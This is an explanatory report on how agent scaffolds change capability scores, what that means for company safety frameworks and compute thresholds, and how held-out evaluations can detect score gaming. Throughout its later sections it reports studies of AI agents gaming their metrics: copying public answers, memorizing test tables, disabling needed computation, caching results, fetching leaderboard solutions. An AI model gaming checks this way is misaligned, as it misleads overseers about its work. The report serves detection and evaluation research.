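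Reporting only the highest score among several scaffolds again introduces the winner's curse, in which the winner's score tends to overstate its ability. Suppose ten scaffolds are equally good, and each has a 70 percent chance of solving any one of 89 tasks in a single attempt. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points, so the top scaffold will score about 77.5 percent on average. Averaging five attempts per task reduces this overstatement from 7.5 points to about 3.3. Testers can remove it by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on a held-out set that the agent and its loop could not see or select on.

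Matching the budget is hard because limits on time, tokens and money may each favor a different scaffold. Some agents also change the model's reasoning effort on their own. Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, a page about a popular test for coding agents, notes that outside testers sometimes can't correct for this, and it lists scores for model-agent pairs rather than for models alone.

A fair test of the sales-report agent's profiler would use several dozen slow programs that nobody consulted while building the agent. The engineer would run the agent on each program with and without the profiler, at the same cost, and time the results with a script that clears the disk between runs.

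### Compute-equivalent gain

A five-point gain on a mathematics test and a five-point gain on a programming test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. For a model trained with an amount of computation *C*, the gain from a scaffold is *C′/C*, where *C′* is the estimated training computation that a model of the same family would need to do equally well without the scaffold.

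If scores on a test rise by *k* points with every tenfold increase in training computation, a scaffold that adds Δ points has a gain of

$$\frac{C'}{C} = 10^{\Delta/k}.$$

A scaffold that adds 20 points has a gain of about 22 if *k* is 15, but only about 6 if *k* is 25, so the result depends heavily on how accurately the trend is known.

Davidson and colleagues collected results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. They could often set only a lower bound on the gain, by finding a small model with an enhancement that beat a larger model without one. For example, GPT-3.5 in the Language Agent Tree Search scaffold outperformed GPT-4 on HumanEval when GPT-4 had only a few worked examples in its prompt. They estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much computation to train, so the gain was above 10. On a mathematics test, having a trained verifier pick the best of 100 solutions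 improved performance more than a 26-fold increase in training computation would. Most of the enhancements they surveyed had gains above 5, but the gain from a single enhancement could vary widely by task. A small model with access to several tools had a gain above 20 on factual questions but showed no clear improvement in translation, despite having a translation tool.

The tree search also used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a plain answer. A test with matched budgets would have given GPT-3.5 about 80 ordinary attempts and some way to choose among them, which might have produced part of the same improvement. A more serious limitation for safety work is that the unit doesn't apply when the bare model can't do a task at all, such as operating laboratory equipment, because there is no meaningful amount of extra training to compare with the scaffold. Davidson and colleagues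 gave no figure for many scaffolds for this reason.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that prompting a model to reason step by step already helped newer models less than older ones. The paper's idea of a "safety buffer," which means starting protections before a model reaches a dangerous level, is now more useful than its estimates.

### Do better scaffolds still help?

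Gundlach and colleagues compared scaffolds using results for 18 models from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of accuracy and cost on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. Most of their comparisons set a general-purpose scaffold against one built for the particular test. In the most extreme cases, the specialist scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold a year, so switching scaffolds in those cases lowers the price as much as roughly two years of progress would.

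They also asked whether models or scaffolds explained more of the differences in accuracy. They converted each accuracy *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), so that a gain from 94 to 95 percent counts for more than one from 50 to 51. A regression on cost and the choice of test explained about 52 percent of the variance. Adding the scaffold as a variable improved the fit more than adding the model did.

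This doesn't mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because a sample with one terrible scaffold and 18 similar models would produce the same result. Most of the scaffolds appear on only one test, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from one that happens to suit its test. Gundlach and colleagues call their work a first pass and stress that many of the results are relative to a single baseline scaffold. They point out that many of the other scaffolds would have looked amazing against a baseline with no tools.

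Their finding that a scaffold's effect differs by model is more useful for planning a safety evaluation. On GAIA, a test of general-assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files, changing the scaffold made some models cheaper and more accurate but others worse. Any two models had only a 58 percent chance of staying in the same order when the scaffold changed. On a test of scientific programming, however, the specialist scaffold consistently improved accuracy and reduced cost. A tester who sees little difference between two scaffolds with one model therefore can't assume the same will be true of the next model.

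In February 2026, the AI evaluation nonprofit METR compared its own scaffolds with the commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models, and found almost no difference in the models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which it succeeds half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in METR's Triframe.

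METR resampled its results many times to judge how far chance could explain the differences. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant. The token budgets were generous, at 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5 in either scaffold. Opus 4.5's preliminary time horizon in Claude Code barely changed when METR raised the limit to 32 million.

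The commercial agents may have been at a disadvantage, because people mostly use them interactively and METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more work, with no user there to accept. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

Triframe is itself a fairly elaborate scaffold, so METR's result doesn't show that elaborate scaffolds are useless, as is sometimes claimed. Before each action, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and still others rate the proposals. The code then carries out only the top-rated action. Codex, by contrast, mostly takes one action after another. METR found that a well-known commercial product did not beat Triframe's repeated selection, but the comparison didn't measure how much either would add to a bare model.

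*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is a more controlled study with preregistered predictions. Five models attempted 139 GAIA questions three times each in three scaffolds: ReAct, planner-actor-rater and planner-then-executor. In the planner-actor-rater scaffold, the model planned, acted and reviewed its own progress in separate roles. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, it wrote a complete plan and passed it to a fresh prompt.

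Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 percent of the harder questions correctly in ReAct and 84 percent in the planner-actor-rater scaffold. This 28-point spread excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault involving the provider's interface. Counting those attempts as wrong reduces the spread to 14 points. GPT-5.5, which the fault did not affect, had a spread of 6 points.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. With the faulty attempts excluded, the prediction held for Anthropic's models on the easier questions, where the spread was 25 points for Haiku (the smallest), 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the spreads were 26, 22 and 28 points. A good scaffold may still help a strong model a lot on work near the model's limit, even if it adds little on easy work.

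The scaffolds differed in their tools as well as in the structure of their loops, and the tools may account for much of the 28-point spread. ReAct had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, and both gave Opus similar advantages over ReAct in Starace's statistical model. The structure did matter for Haiku, which got only 23 percent of the easier questions right in the planner-then-executor scaffold, clearly fewer than in the planner-actor-rater scaffold with the same tools. Starace also left the models' extended reasoning switched off, so written plans may have helped more than they would in normal use.

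### One model in ten scaffolds

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, such as compiling old software or training a small text classifier. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, and many teams have tuned scaffolds for it. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) collects the published scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and adds its own, from a scaffold that software designed. The scores range from 58.0 to 81.8 percent.

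The highest of them was later revised. The Terminal-Bench team reported in its *Leaderboard Integrity Update* that ForgeCode's agent had, in multiple instances, fetched a solution from the internet and put it in its own notes. The team changed those trials to failures. Codesota's *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6* page listed the pair at 79.8 percent in late April 2026, probably because of this rescoring.

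| Scaffold | Opus 4.6 on version 2.0 | What to know about the score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 58.0% | Rose by about 12 points when the maintainers repaired faulty tasks |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9% | The benchmark's own baseline scaffold |
| Mux, Droid, TongAgents, MAYA-V2, Terminus-KIRA, Capy | 66.5% to 75.3% | Leaderboard entries, in ascending order |
| Meta-Harness | 76.4% | Lee and colleagues searched for the scaffold and scored it on the same 89 tasks |
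| ForgeCode | 81.8% | Later rescored, and Lee and colleagues could not reproduce it from the public code |

Some of the remaining spread came from faults in the tasks. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited version 2.0 and found problems in 28 of the 89 tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions, some tasks relied on outside software that had since changed, and some limits on time or memory were too tight. Terminal-Bench (2026) released a repaired version, 2.1, and the largest gain it reported was 12.1 points, for Opus 4.6 in Claude Code. That is about half the gap between Claude Code and ForgeCode in the table. Other scaffolds also gained, so we can't compare Claude Code's new score with their old ones.

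The time limit mattered even more. Buchanan and colleagues ran OpenAI's models in two scaffolds, Codex and Terminus 2. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex, and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini about 30 points higher. When they allowed up to 32 times as long, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini. More than half of all failed attempts at the standard limit had run out of time. Terminus 2 was slower, and a tester who saw only the standard scores would have mistaken much of that slowness for a lack of ability.

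By July 2026, the gaps between scaffolds running the same model were fairly small on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 percent in Codex and 78.2 percent in Terminus 2. Three Claude models scored 2.7 to 4.3 points higher in Anthropic's scaffold than in Terminus 2. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower in Google's scaffold, at 66.3 percent, than in Terminus 2, at 74.4 percent. Each score had a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points.

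### Cheaper, or able to do more?

Plotting the share of tasks solved against the budget, as Buchanan and colleagues did, resolves much of the conflict. A better scaffold can move this curve to the left, so that the model solves the same tasks on a smaller budget. It can also raise the right-hand end, so that the model solves tasks it would otherwise never solve.

Gundlach and colleagues' hundredfold figure describes a shift to the left, since it compares costs at equal accuracy. METR compared results near the right-hand end, where another 24 million tokens made little difference. Both findings can be true of the same pair of scaffolds. Suppose a model reaches 80 percent accuracy at $1 per task in one scaffold and $100 in another. A test will show a large gap in capability if it caps spending at $5 per task, but none if it allows $200.

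A scaffold that only saves money can still make a system more dangerous. Someone with $1,000 to spend on one task can make 1,000 attempts with a scaffold that costs $1 per attempt, but only ten with one that costs $100. If a best-of-*n* loop chooses among the attempts, the cheaper scaffold allows 5.9 nats of selection pressure, compared with 1.4 for the other. Speed matters too. An attacker who can wait a month may not care if a scaffold is 32 times slower, but one who has to finish before somebody notices the intrusion will.

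Most of the other differences come from the choice of baseline. GPT-5 gained so much from Zhang and colleagues' scaffold because it could hardly work through a long list without one. METR compared loops that already worked. Giving a bare model a working loop usually adds a lot of capability, while replacing one working loop with another adds less unless the first lacks a necessary tool, suits the model badly or runs out of time.

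Easy benchmarks can hide a scaffold's advantage, because when scores are already near 100 percent, a better scaffold can raise them only slightly. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 74.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 14.6 percent on the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, so results from the older version may be a poor guide to how much scaffolds help on the newer one. Large gaps between scaffolds remain on some hard tests. On a set of 101 financial-modeling tasks that Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists among other benchmarks, OpenAI's Astra scored 15.8 percent in Codex and 7.9 percent in ChatGPT, a twofold difference that amounts to only eight tasks.

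Much larger scaffolds than these are already in use. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to find the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI published in September 2026. Comparisons between single agents reveal little about how much capability is added by running that many in parallel.

Elicitation also takes skilled labor, and testers tend to divide it unevenly among models. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models in its main study of time horizons and did less for the others, and that METR treats its published figures as lower bounds. Starace also cites Pimpale and colleagues, who found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33 percent on a set of software repairs with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with a lot. Someone who saw only the lower score could have set a safety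 threshold at 50 percent and believed the model was well below it.

### What company frameworks count

Several AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are plans for deciding when a model needs stronger protections. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A framework can set its thresholds by what a whole system could do and still rely on tests that use only a weak scaffold.

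The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines several thresholds in terms of AI systems and what people could do with them. One threshold is whether a well-resourced team using the model could develop novel chemical or biological weapons without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy's example of such a team is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. That team could afford a good scaffold, so the model's failure in a simple scaffold would be weak evidence that it is below the threshold.

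A model reaches another threshold, for AI research, if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automation. A new scaffold could bring a model to the cost limit without any retraining. For example, if agents could do all the work but cost 50 times as much as the staff, a scaffold that cut the agents' cost to a tenth would bring it down to five times.

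Anthropic writes that it cannot yet be highly specific about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Its policy instead relies on analyses and arguments that make a strong case for safety. This is reasonable in a fast-moving field, but it means readers have to check each argument to see which scaffolds and budgets the evidence covers.

Scaffolds matter most when a safety argument rests on what a model cannot do. Anthropic accepts that the case that misaligned AI systems pose little risk of sabotage may at first rely heavily on limits to their capabilities. In October 2026, METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined the company's claim that this risk was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or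 alignment training. A better scaffold could undermine that reason without any change to the weights or safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that scaffolds affect capability more than they affect scores on safety benchmarks. In a 2026 study cited by Starace, Gringras tested six leading models in four deployment configurations and found only small effects on measured safety once the evaluation format was held constant. If this also holds for agents with powerful tools, a better scaffold will increase a model's ability to do harm but leave its willingness about the same. Better scaffolds would then weaken a safety case based on the model's incompetence more than one based on its good behavior. But the study doesn't rule out that benchmark answers are a poor guide to how agents behave.

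The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of capability, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to explain how its practices fit new laws, and said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). But in August, OpenAI called its original framework, mostly written in December 2023, obsolete for systems capable of autonomous hacking, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

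OpenAI went further in November 2026. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments for safety, and required a review before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release. A safety case is a good place to record assumptions about a scaffold, such as how many agents may work together and which tools they have. Each review can check those assumptions, but the scaffold may improve long after the last review.

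### When only the scaffold changes

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to models it uses internally. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must update its assessment if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk. An integration connects a model to other software, so this rule can cover a change to the scaffold alone. But a company may not know that an integration raises risk until it runs the test.

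A law that selects models by training computation cannot account for such a change. The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and later puts it in a scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on some test. On that test, the system performs like a plain model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, yet the model remains below the threshold. The gain may not carry over to other tests, so the two systems may not be equally capable overall. A computation threshold is still an easy way to choose which models to examine more closely, provided that nobody treats a model below it as safe.

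Companies also don't control every scaffold. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that many more people can improve a trained model than can afford to train one. A customer may build a better scaffold than the one the company tested, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do so without the company knowing. A rule that requires new tests when the company changes its own scaffold will miss these cases. Repeating the tests every few months with the best scaffolds then available would catch some of them.

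Between tests, the safety buffer can protect against improvements that nobody has measured yet. If a score of *D* on some test would indicate danger, and better scaffolds might add up to *g* points before the next evaluation, protections should start at

$$D - g.$$

With *D* at 80 percent, a buffer based on GPT-5.5's spread in Starace's study would start protections at 74 percent. One based on Opus 4.7's larger spread would start them at 52 percent. The safe choice of *g* depends on the model, so a company can't base it on another model's results. Running at least one alternative scaffold, as Starace suggests, takes few resources and can reveal that a score depends heavily on the scaffold. But a small gap between two scaffolds doesn't rule out a third that does much better.

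## How to test whether a loop is gaming its own score

A scaffold can raise a score by making the system better at its task or by exploiting how the score is calculated, and the score alone doesn't show which happened. An outside user discovered Sakana AI's inflated speedups by examining the programs. Developers can do a similar check themselves by keeping a second evaluation that the loop cannot access.

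### Two scores at every step

The basic test goes like this:

1. Before the run, set aside an evaluation that comes closer to the real goal, and store it where neither the agent nor the loop can read it.
2. Run the loop normally on its visible score, and save the version it would return at each step.
3. After the run, score the saved versions on both evaluations and plot both scores against the number of steps.

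If the visible and held-out scores rise together, the loop is finding real improvements. If the visible score keeps rising while the held-out score levels off or falls, the extra steps are raising the visible score without improving quality.

Held-out scoring has to come at the end, because a score that enters a prompt or decides which version survives becomes part of the loop. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) applies this rule to agents that write their own tests, using the hidden evaluation only for offline reporting and keeping the results out of every file and prompt the agent can see. The warning sign is high marks on the agent's own tests while its true performance is low, falling or not recovering.

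One run is rarely enough to reveal an exploit. If an exploit appears in 5 percent of runs, as the transaction-scheduling one did, ten runs have a 60 percent chance of missing it, and a 95 percent chance of seeing it requires 59 runs.

### Where to stop the sales-report agent

Suppose the sales-report loop times its programs on the sales file for March. For the held-out test, the engineer uses files from six other months, clears the disk before each run and times only the first run. These invented results show the version that the loop would return after each round:

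| Round | Visible: average of ten runs on March | Held-out: first run on other months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 s (1.0×) | 60 s (1.0×) |
| 5 | 40 s (1.5×) | 40 s (1.5×) |
| 10 | 30 s (2.0×) | 31 s (1.9×) |
| 20 | 24 s (2.5×) | 27 s (2.2×) |
| 25 | 22 s (2.7×) | 27.5 s (2.2×) |
| 30 | 3.45 s (17.4×) | 30 s (2.0×) |
| 40 | 3.31 s (18.1×) | 33 s (1.8×) |

The first ten rounds produce real improvements. After that, the model starts fitting the program to March's data, perhaps by sizing its tables for the number of products sold that month, and the visible speedup grows larger than the real one. By round 30, the program stores the report, so the first run takes 30 seconds and each of the other nine takes half a second. By round 40, it spends 33 seconds on the first run so that it can read the report back in a hundredth of a second, which improves the average but makes the company wait longer.

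The engineer should install the version from round 20, which has the best held-out time. Left alone, the loop would have returned the round-40 version and reported an 18-fold speedup. If each held-out time has a standard error of 1 second, the difference between two of them has a standard error of about 1.4 seconds. Rounds 20 and 25 are therefore indistinguishable, the 3-second slowdown at round 30 is probably real, and the 6-second slowdown at round 40 almost certainly is.

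The engineer used the held-out files to choose round 20 from seven versions, so 27 seconds is probably a little optimistic. Timing that version on the five months still unused would give an estimate unaffected by that selection.

The problem grows if the engineer uses the same six files to judge every new run. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a hidden test reused across many proposals needs a separate argument that it is still valid. The damage may be modest in practice. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that repeated queries to a validation set can in principle produce a large gap between measured and true performance, yet many heavily reused machine-learning benchmarks remain informative.

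### Gaming, overfitting and noise

A gap between the curves doesn't prove gaming. *AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on agents that do machine-learning research, lists several causes. Agents may game metrics that they report themselves. The search may overfit because it uses one validation set both to steer and to pick the final answer. Bugs can inflate a score, or the code that reads the score can misread it. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which choosing final submissions by test score instead of validation score raised the share that won medals in past data-science contests by 9 to 13 percentage points. Together, these problems can greatly worsen a loop's results even without a major exploit.

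The three main causes differ in what the program does. With noise, the same program gets a different score when measured again. An overfitted program does the real work, but in a way that suits the visible examples better than others. A program that games the score gets it without doing the work the score is supposed to measure.

The engineer can separate these causes by changing one condition at a time. Here are two of the versions from the table, with more invented timings:

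| Version | Score the loop recorded | Same script again | March, clean disk, one run | Other months, clean disk, one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 25 | 22 s | 22.5 s | 22.5 s | 27.5 s |
| Round 30 | 3.45 s | 3.5 s | 30 s | 30 s |

Repeating the script changes little, so almost none of either gap is due to luck. The round-25 version slows down only when the data change, which suggests overfitting. The round-30 version slows down when the engineer clears the disk, even on the same March file, so its advantage came from how the timer worked.

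This procedure can't settle every case. The memorized-table "compiler" from Zhao and colleagues' benchmark would fail only when the inputs changed, as an overfitted program would, so someone has to read the code to tell them apart.

The winner's curse alone rarely explains a large gap between visible score and true accuracy. If a loop tests ten classifiers on 200 visible examples, and each has a true accuracy of 81 percent, the top scorer will average about 85 percent, so a perfect visible score would need another explanation.

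The held-out test may also be harder than the visible one. *FML-bench* (2026) subtracts the held-out improvement from the visible improvement and takes a negative result as a sign of a harder test. This seems backward, because a harder test would usually lower the held-out improvement and make the difference positive. Running the original program on the same held-out tests is a more reliable check, because if it fails them too, the optimization didn't cause the failure.

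Sometimes the held-out test covers a part of the job that the visible test left out. Zhao and colleagues examined a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under continuous human supervision. Its developers had relied on a standard suite of more than 900 valid C programs. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of Zhao and colleagues' visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected. On valid programs that combined several features, it passed over 97 percent. Zhao and colleagues call the 14.5-point difference a reward hacking gap, but "missing tests" describes it better, since nothing suggests that the model exploited the suite.

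### Feedback can cause gaming with fixed weights

A loop's score can drift away from quality even if the loop doesn't select among candidates or train the model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had the same model act as both an author, who edits a college application essay, and a judge, who scores it and suggests changes. The author rewrote each essay five times using the judge's advice. Three human readers then graded every version using the judge's rubric, without seeing the conversation that produced it.

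When GPT-3.5 both rewrote and judged the essays, the judge and the human readers gave the originals similar scores, but the judge rated the rewritten essays much higher than people did. In the last round, human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both scores kept improving only on the grammar and punctuation part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but human scores rose toward the end.

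Pan and colleagues also had a copy of the judge score each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the inflated scores came from the judge that had taken part in the editing, and the essays hadn't become generally good at fooling GPT-3.5. Some of the gap may have appeared because the judge became more lenient, rather than because the author found a weakness. The gap was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, even just one, and statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. With only 23 essays in each setting, the study could have missed a smaller effect in the second case. Still, a developer can rescore the final outputs with a copy of the judge that hasn't seen the loop's history, which takes little extra compute.

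Researchers call this in-context reward hacking, because the change comes from text in the model's prompt. Another team, whose first author is also named Pan, concurrently used the term for a different failure. According to the first Pan team, the second had a model revise tweets to increase engagement, and the tweets became more toxic as a side effect. A held-out measure of engagement might have shown a real gain and missed the toxicity, so the held-out test also has to include harms that the visible score ignores.

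Later studies found related behavior in stronger models. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's early reasoning models could game a task after reflecting on earlier attempts within the prompt. Previous work had produced such behavior by training models on a series of easily gamed tasks, but these models had no such training.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Online and Offline RL*, tested the effect of wrong feedback by swapping the expected outputs of two visible tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that no correct program could pass both. The models then revised their programs for up to eight turns, seeing one failed visible test at a time. Accuracy on the hidden tests declined for all six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's accuracy kept falling over the turns, whereas with the original, correct tests it had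 kept improving.

Most of these failures look more like misplaced trust in the tests than cheating. For most models, the largest share of identified errors, 40 to 70 percent, came from drifting away from the problem statement. The model seemed to take a bad test as a sign that it had misunderstood the task. Hard-coding the expected answer was fairly rare in most models, but common in one small model that the team had trained to revise programs using correct tests. When the team added examples with wrong tests to that model's training, the identified cases of hard-coding fell from 435 to 15. Without such a safeguard, a retry loop with faulty tests can turn a correct program into a wrong one, even if the model is trying to follow the instructions.

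### Does gaming grow with more steps?

Zhao and colleagues ran the visible-versus-held-out test on a large scale in an earlier paper, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). Three models, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, each ran for 100 steps inside the same tree search. They tested five configurations of the search, one without self-critique and four with it, and repeated every combination of model, configuration and task for a total of three runs each.

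The tasks came from two benchmarks. In 43 tasks from KernelBench, agents speed up kernels, small programs for graphics chips. The loop's feedback was how fast each kernel ran on its own, while the held-out test measured training speed with the kernel inside a full model-training program. In ten tasks from ALE-Bench, agents write heuristics for problems such as packing and scheduling. The loop's feedback was the score on a limited set of cases, and the held-out test used the full set.

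In 73.8 percent of the KernelBench runs and 46.8 percent of the ALE-Bench runs, the visible score improved but the held-out score did not. The paper counts all of these runs as reward hacking, a very broad definition. It acknowledges that on ALE-Bench, reward hacking in this sense means overfitting to the visible cases.

On KernelBench the definition can even count an honest improvement. If a kernel accounts for a fraction *f* of training time and an agent makes it *s* times as fast, training as a whole speeds up by a factor of

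$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}.$$

Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes 1 percent of the total running time gives an overall speedup of only 1.005 times. If the timing has a random error of 1 percent, a gain this small will look like no gain about three times in ten. The paper also describes real exploits, such as turning off calculations that training needs or writing code that works only for a narrow range of input sizes, but it doesn't report what share of the 73.8 percent they make up.

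The definition also misses some gaming. The sales-report version from round 30 appears to be 17 times faster than the original but is only twice as fast. Since the held-out score improved, the paper's rule would not flag it. The paper also reports the size of the gap, which would catch this case. GPT-5.1-Codex shows why both measures are useful. Without self-critique, it had the lowest hacking rate of the three models on KernelBench, at 70.5 percent, but the largest average gap.

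In the best-known result, hacking on KernelBench rose from 26.4 percent at step 10 to 57.8 percent at step 100. The paper describes these figures both as the percentage of reward hacking and as the gap between the shares of tasks with visible and real success. The two are equal only if no run makes a real gain without a visible one. Both descriptions are hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 73.8 percent, because every run lasted 100 steps. The increase is large enough to take seriously, but the exact levels are uncertain.

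Part of the increase may also come from how hacking is counted. A run can count as hacking only after its visible score improves, and more runs reach that point as the search continues. Suppose 30 percent of runs have a visible gain at step 10 and 60 percent at step 100, and 80 percent of those gains are false at both steps. The hacking rate would double from 24 to 48 percent, even though a visible gain would be just as trustworthy as before. Plotting the share of visible gains that are false at each step would show whether later gains deserve less trust.

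In one run from Zhao and colleagues' later benchmark, the search itself made the result worse. Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the held-out ones. The tree search then found the memorized table, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and chose it over the compiler. Across the benchmark, more steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and held-out scores, and the worst cases often got worse. Deliberate exploits like this one were rare, however.

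The team also tried having the model review its own search history for signs of gaming, then adding any warning to later prompts. These are the hacking rates averaged over the three models:

| When the model reviewed its work | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| At random, after 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| At random, after 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| At random, after 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
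| After each new best visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15 percent of steps helped but reviewing 10 or 20 percent did not, and there is no obvious reason for the difference, so an engineer shouldn't rely on that result until someone repeats it. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, but it lowered the rate on KernelBench by 19 points and raised it on ALE-Bench by 21. This may be because a model can recognize a disabled calculation by reading the code, while a packing rule that happens to suit the visible cases looks like any other.

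Changing the scaffold may do more. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, repeated the KernelBench test on 38 pairs of kernels and training programs. An agent with a simple tree search had a hacking rate of 55 percent (21 pairs). The rate fell to 32 percent (12 pairs) after an automatic process rewrote the agent's scaffold, keeping rewrites that did well on scores hidden from the agent. The drop is about two standard errors if the pairs are independent, so chance could explain it.

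### When the answers are in the folder

A more direct way to identify gaming is to read what the agent wrote in every round. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chasing the Public Score* for 13 models on 34 machine-learning tasks, running each combination three times, for a total of 1,326 runs. Each agent had a folder with training data and a public evaluation set that included the correct answers. For up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reported the latest public score and demanded a better one. A private evaluation set stayed hidden.

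Another model, GPT-5.4, classified the suspicious rounds by whether the agent had used the public answers as a shortcut. It agreed with human reviewers on 92 percent of a sample, and 15 of its 17 errors were exploits it missed. By this count, 403 runs, or 30 percent, contained at least one exploit. The paper's conclusion gives 462 without explaining the difference. Exploits appeared on all 34 tasks and with 12 of the 13 models.

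This method separates gaming from ordinary overfitting far better than a score gap does. About 53 percent of the exploitative rounds copied the answers directly, and 47 percent trained a model on them. Roughly 10 percent adjusted a model's settings to suit the public set, which many people would just call overfitting. (Some rounds did more than one of these.)

Reading the code also catches exploits that the two-curve test would almost miss. On a task that involved converting Russian text to its spoken form, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the answers and scored 100 percent in public and 97 percent in private. After the prompt forbade copying, it scored 97 percent on both. The public score in the first run didn't measure how well the method worked, even though the gap was only 3 points. On a task that involved locating characters in old Japanese documents, Claude Opus 4.6 copied answers in the same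 way and got a perfect public score and a private score of zero.

Stronger models exploited the public answers more often, with a rank correlation of 0.77 between private performance and exploitation rate after five rounds. But in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, stronger models had smaller gaps. The two results reflect different behavior. Much of the gap in that benchmark came from unfinished or badly integrated programs, which better models write less often, while copying answers from a file takes some initiative. A smaller gap therefore doesn't guarantee less deliberate gaming.

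The user's messages strongly affected exploitation, even with the same model weights. In smaller tests with four models and three tasks, the first exploit came at round 19.7 on average with mild encouragement, 12.2 with abusive messages and 4.1 with demanding ones. The main study used the demanding messages, so its 30 percent rate may be too high for a politer user. An explicit rule against using the public answers cut the number of runs with exploitation from all 12 to one, while a softer reminder that the answers belonged to a held-out test cut it only to nine. Twelve runs per setting is a small sample, but a drop from 12 to one is hard to attribute to chance.

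### GPU kernels on unseen inputs

Since the Sakana episode, people who test GPU kernels have paid more attention to whether a speedup survives outside the original test. Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, gave commercial coding agents 196 kernel tasks, each with several visible input sizes. They then tried the finished kernels on eight new configurations per task, including very large inputs, awkward sizes such as prime numbers, and shapes from real models. For kernels that still worked, they defined the gap as

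$$\Delta_g = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{seen}} - \bar{s}_{\text{unseen}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{seen}}},$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average speedup. If a kernel is 4 times as fast on visible inputs and 3 times as fast on new ones, the gap is 0.25.

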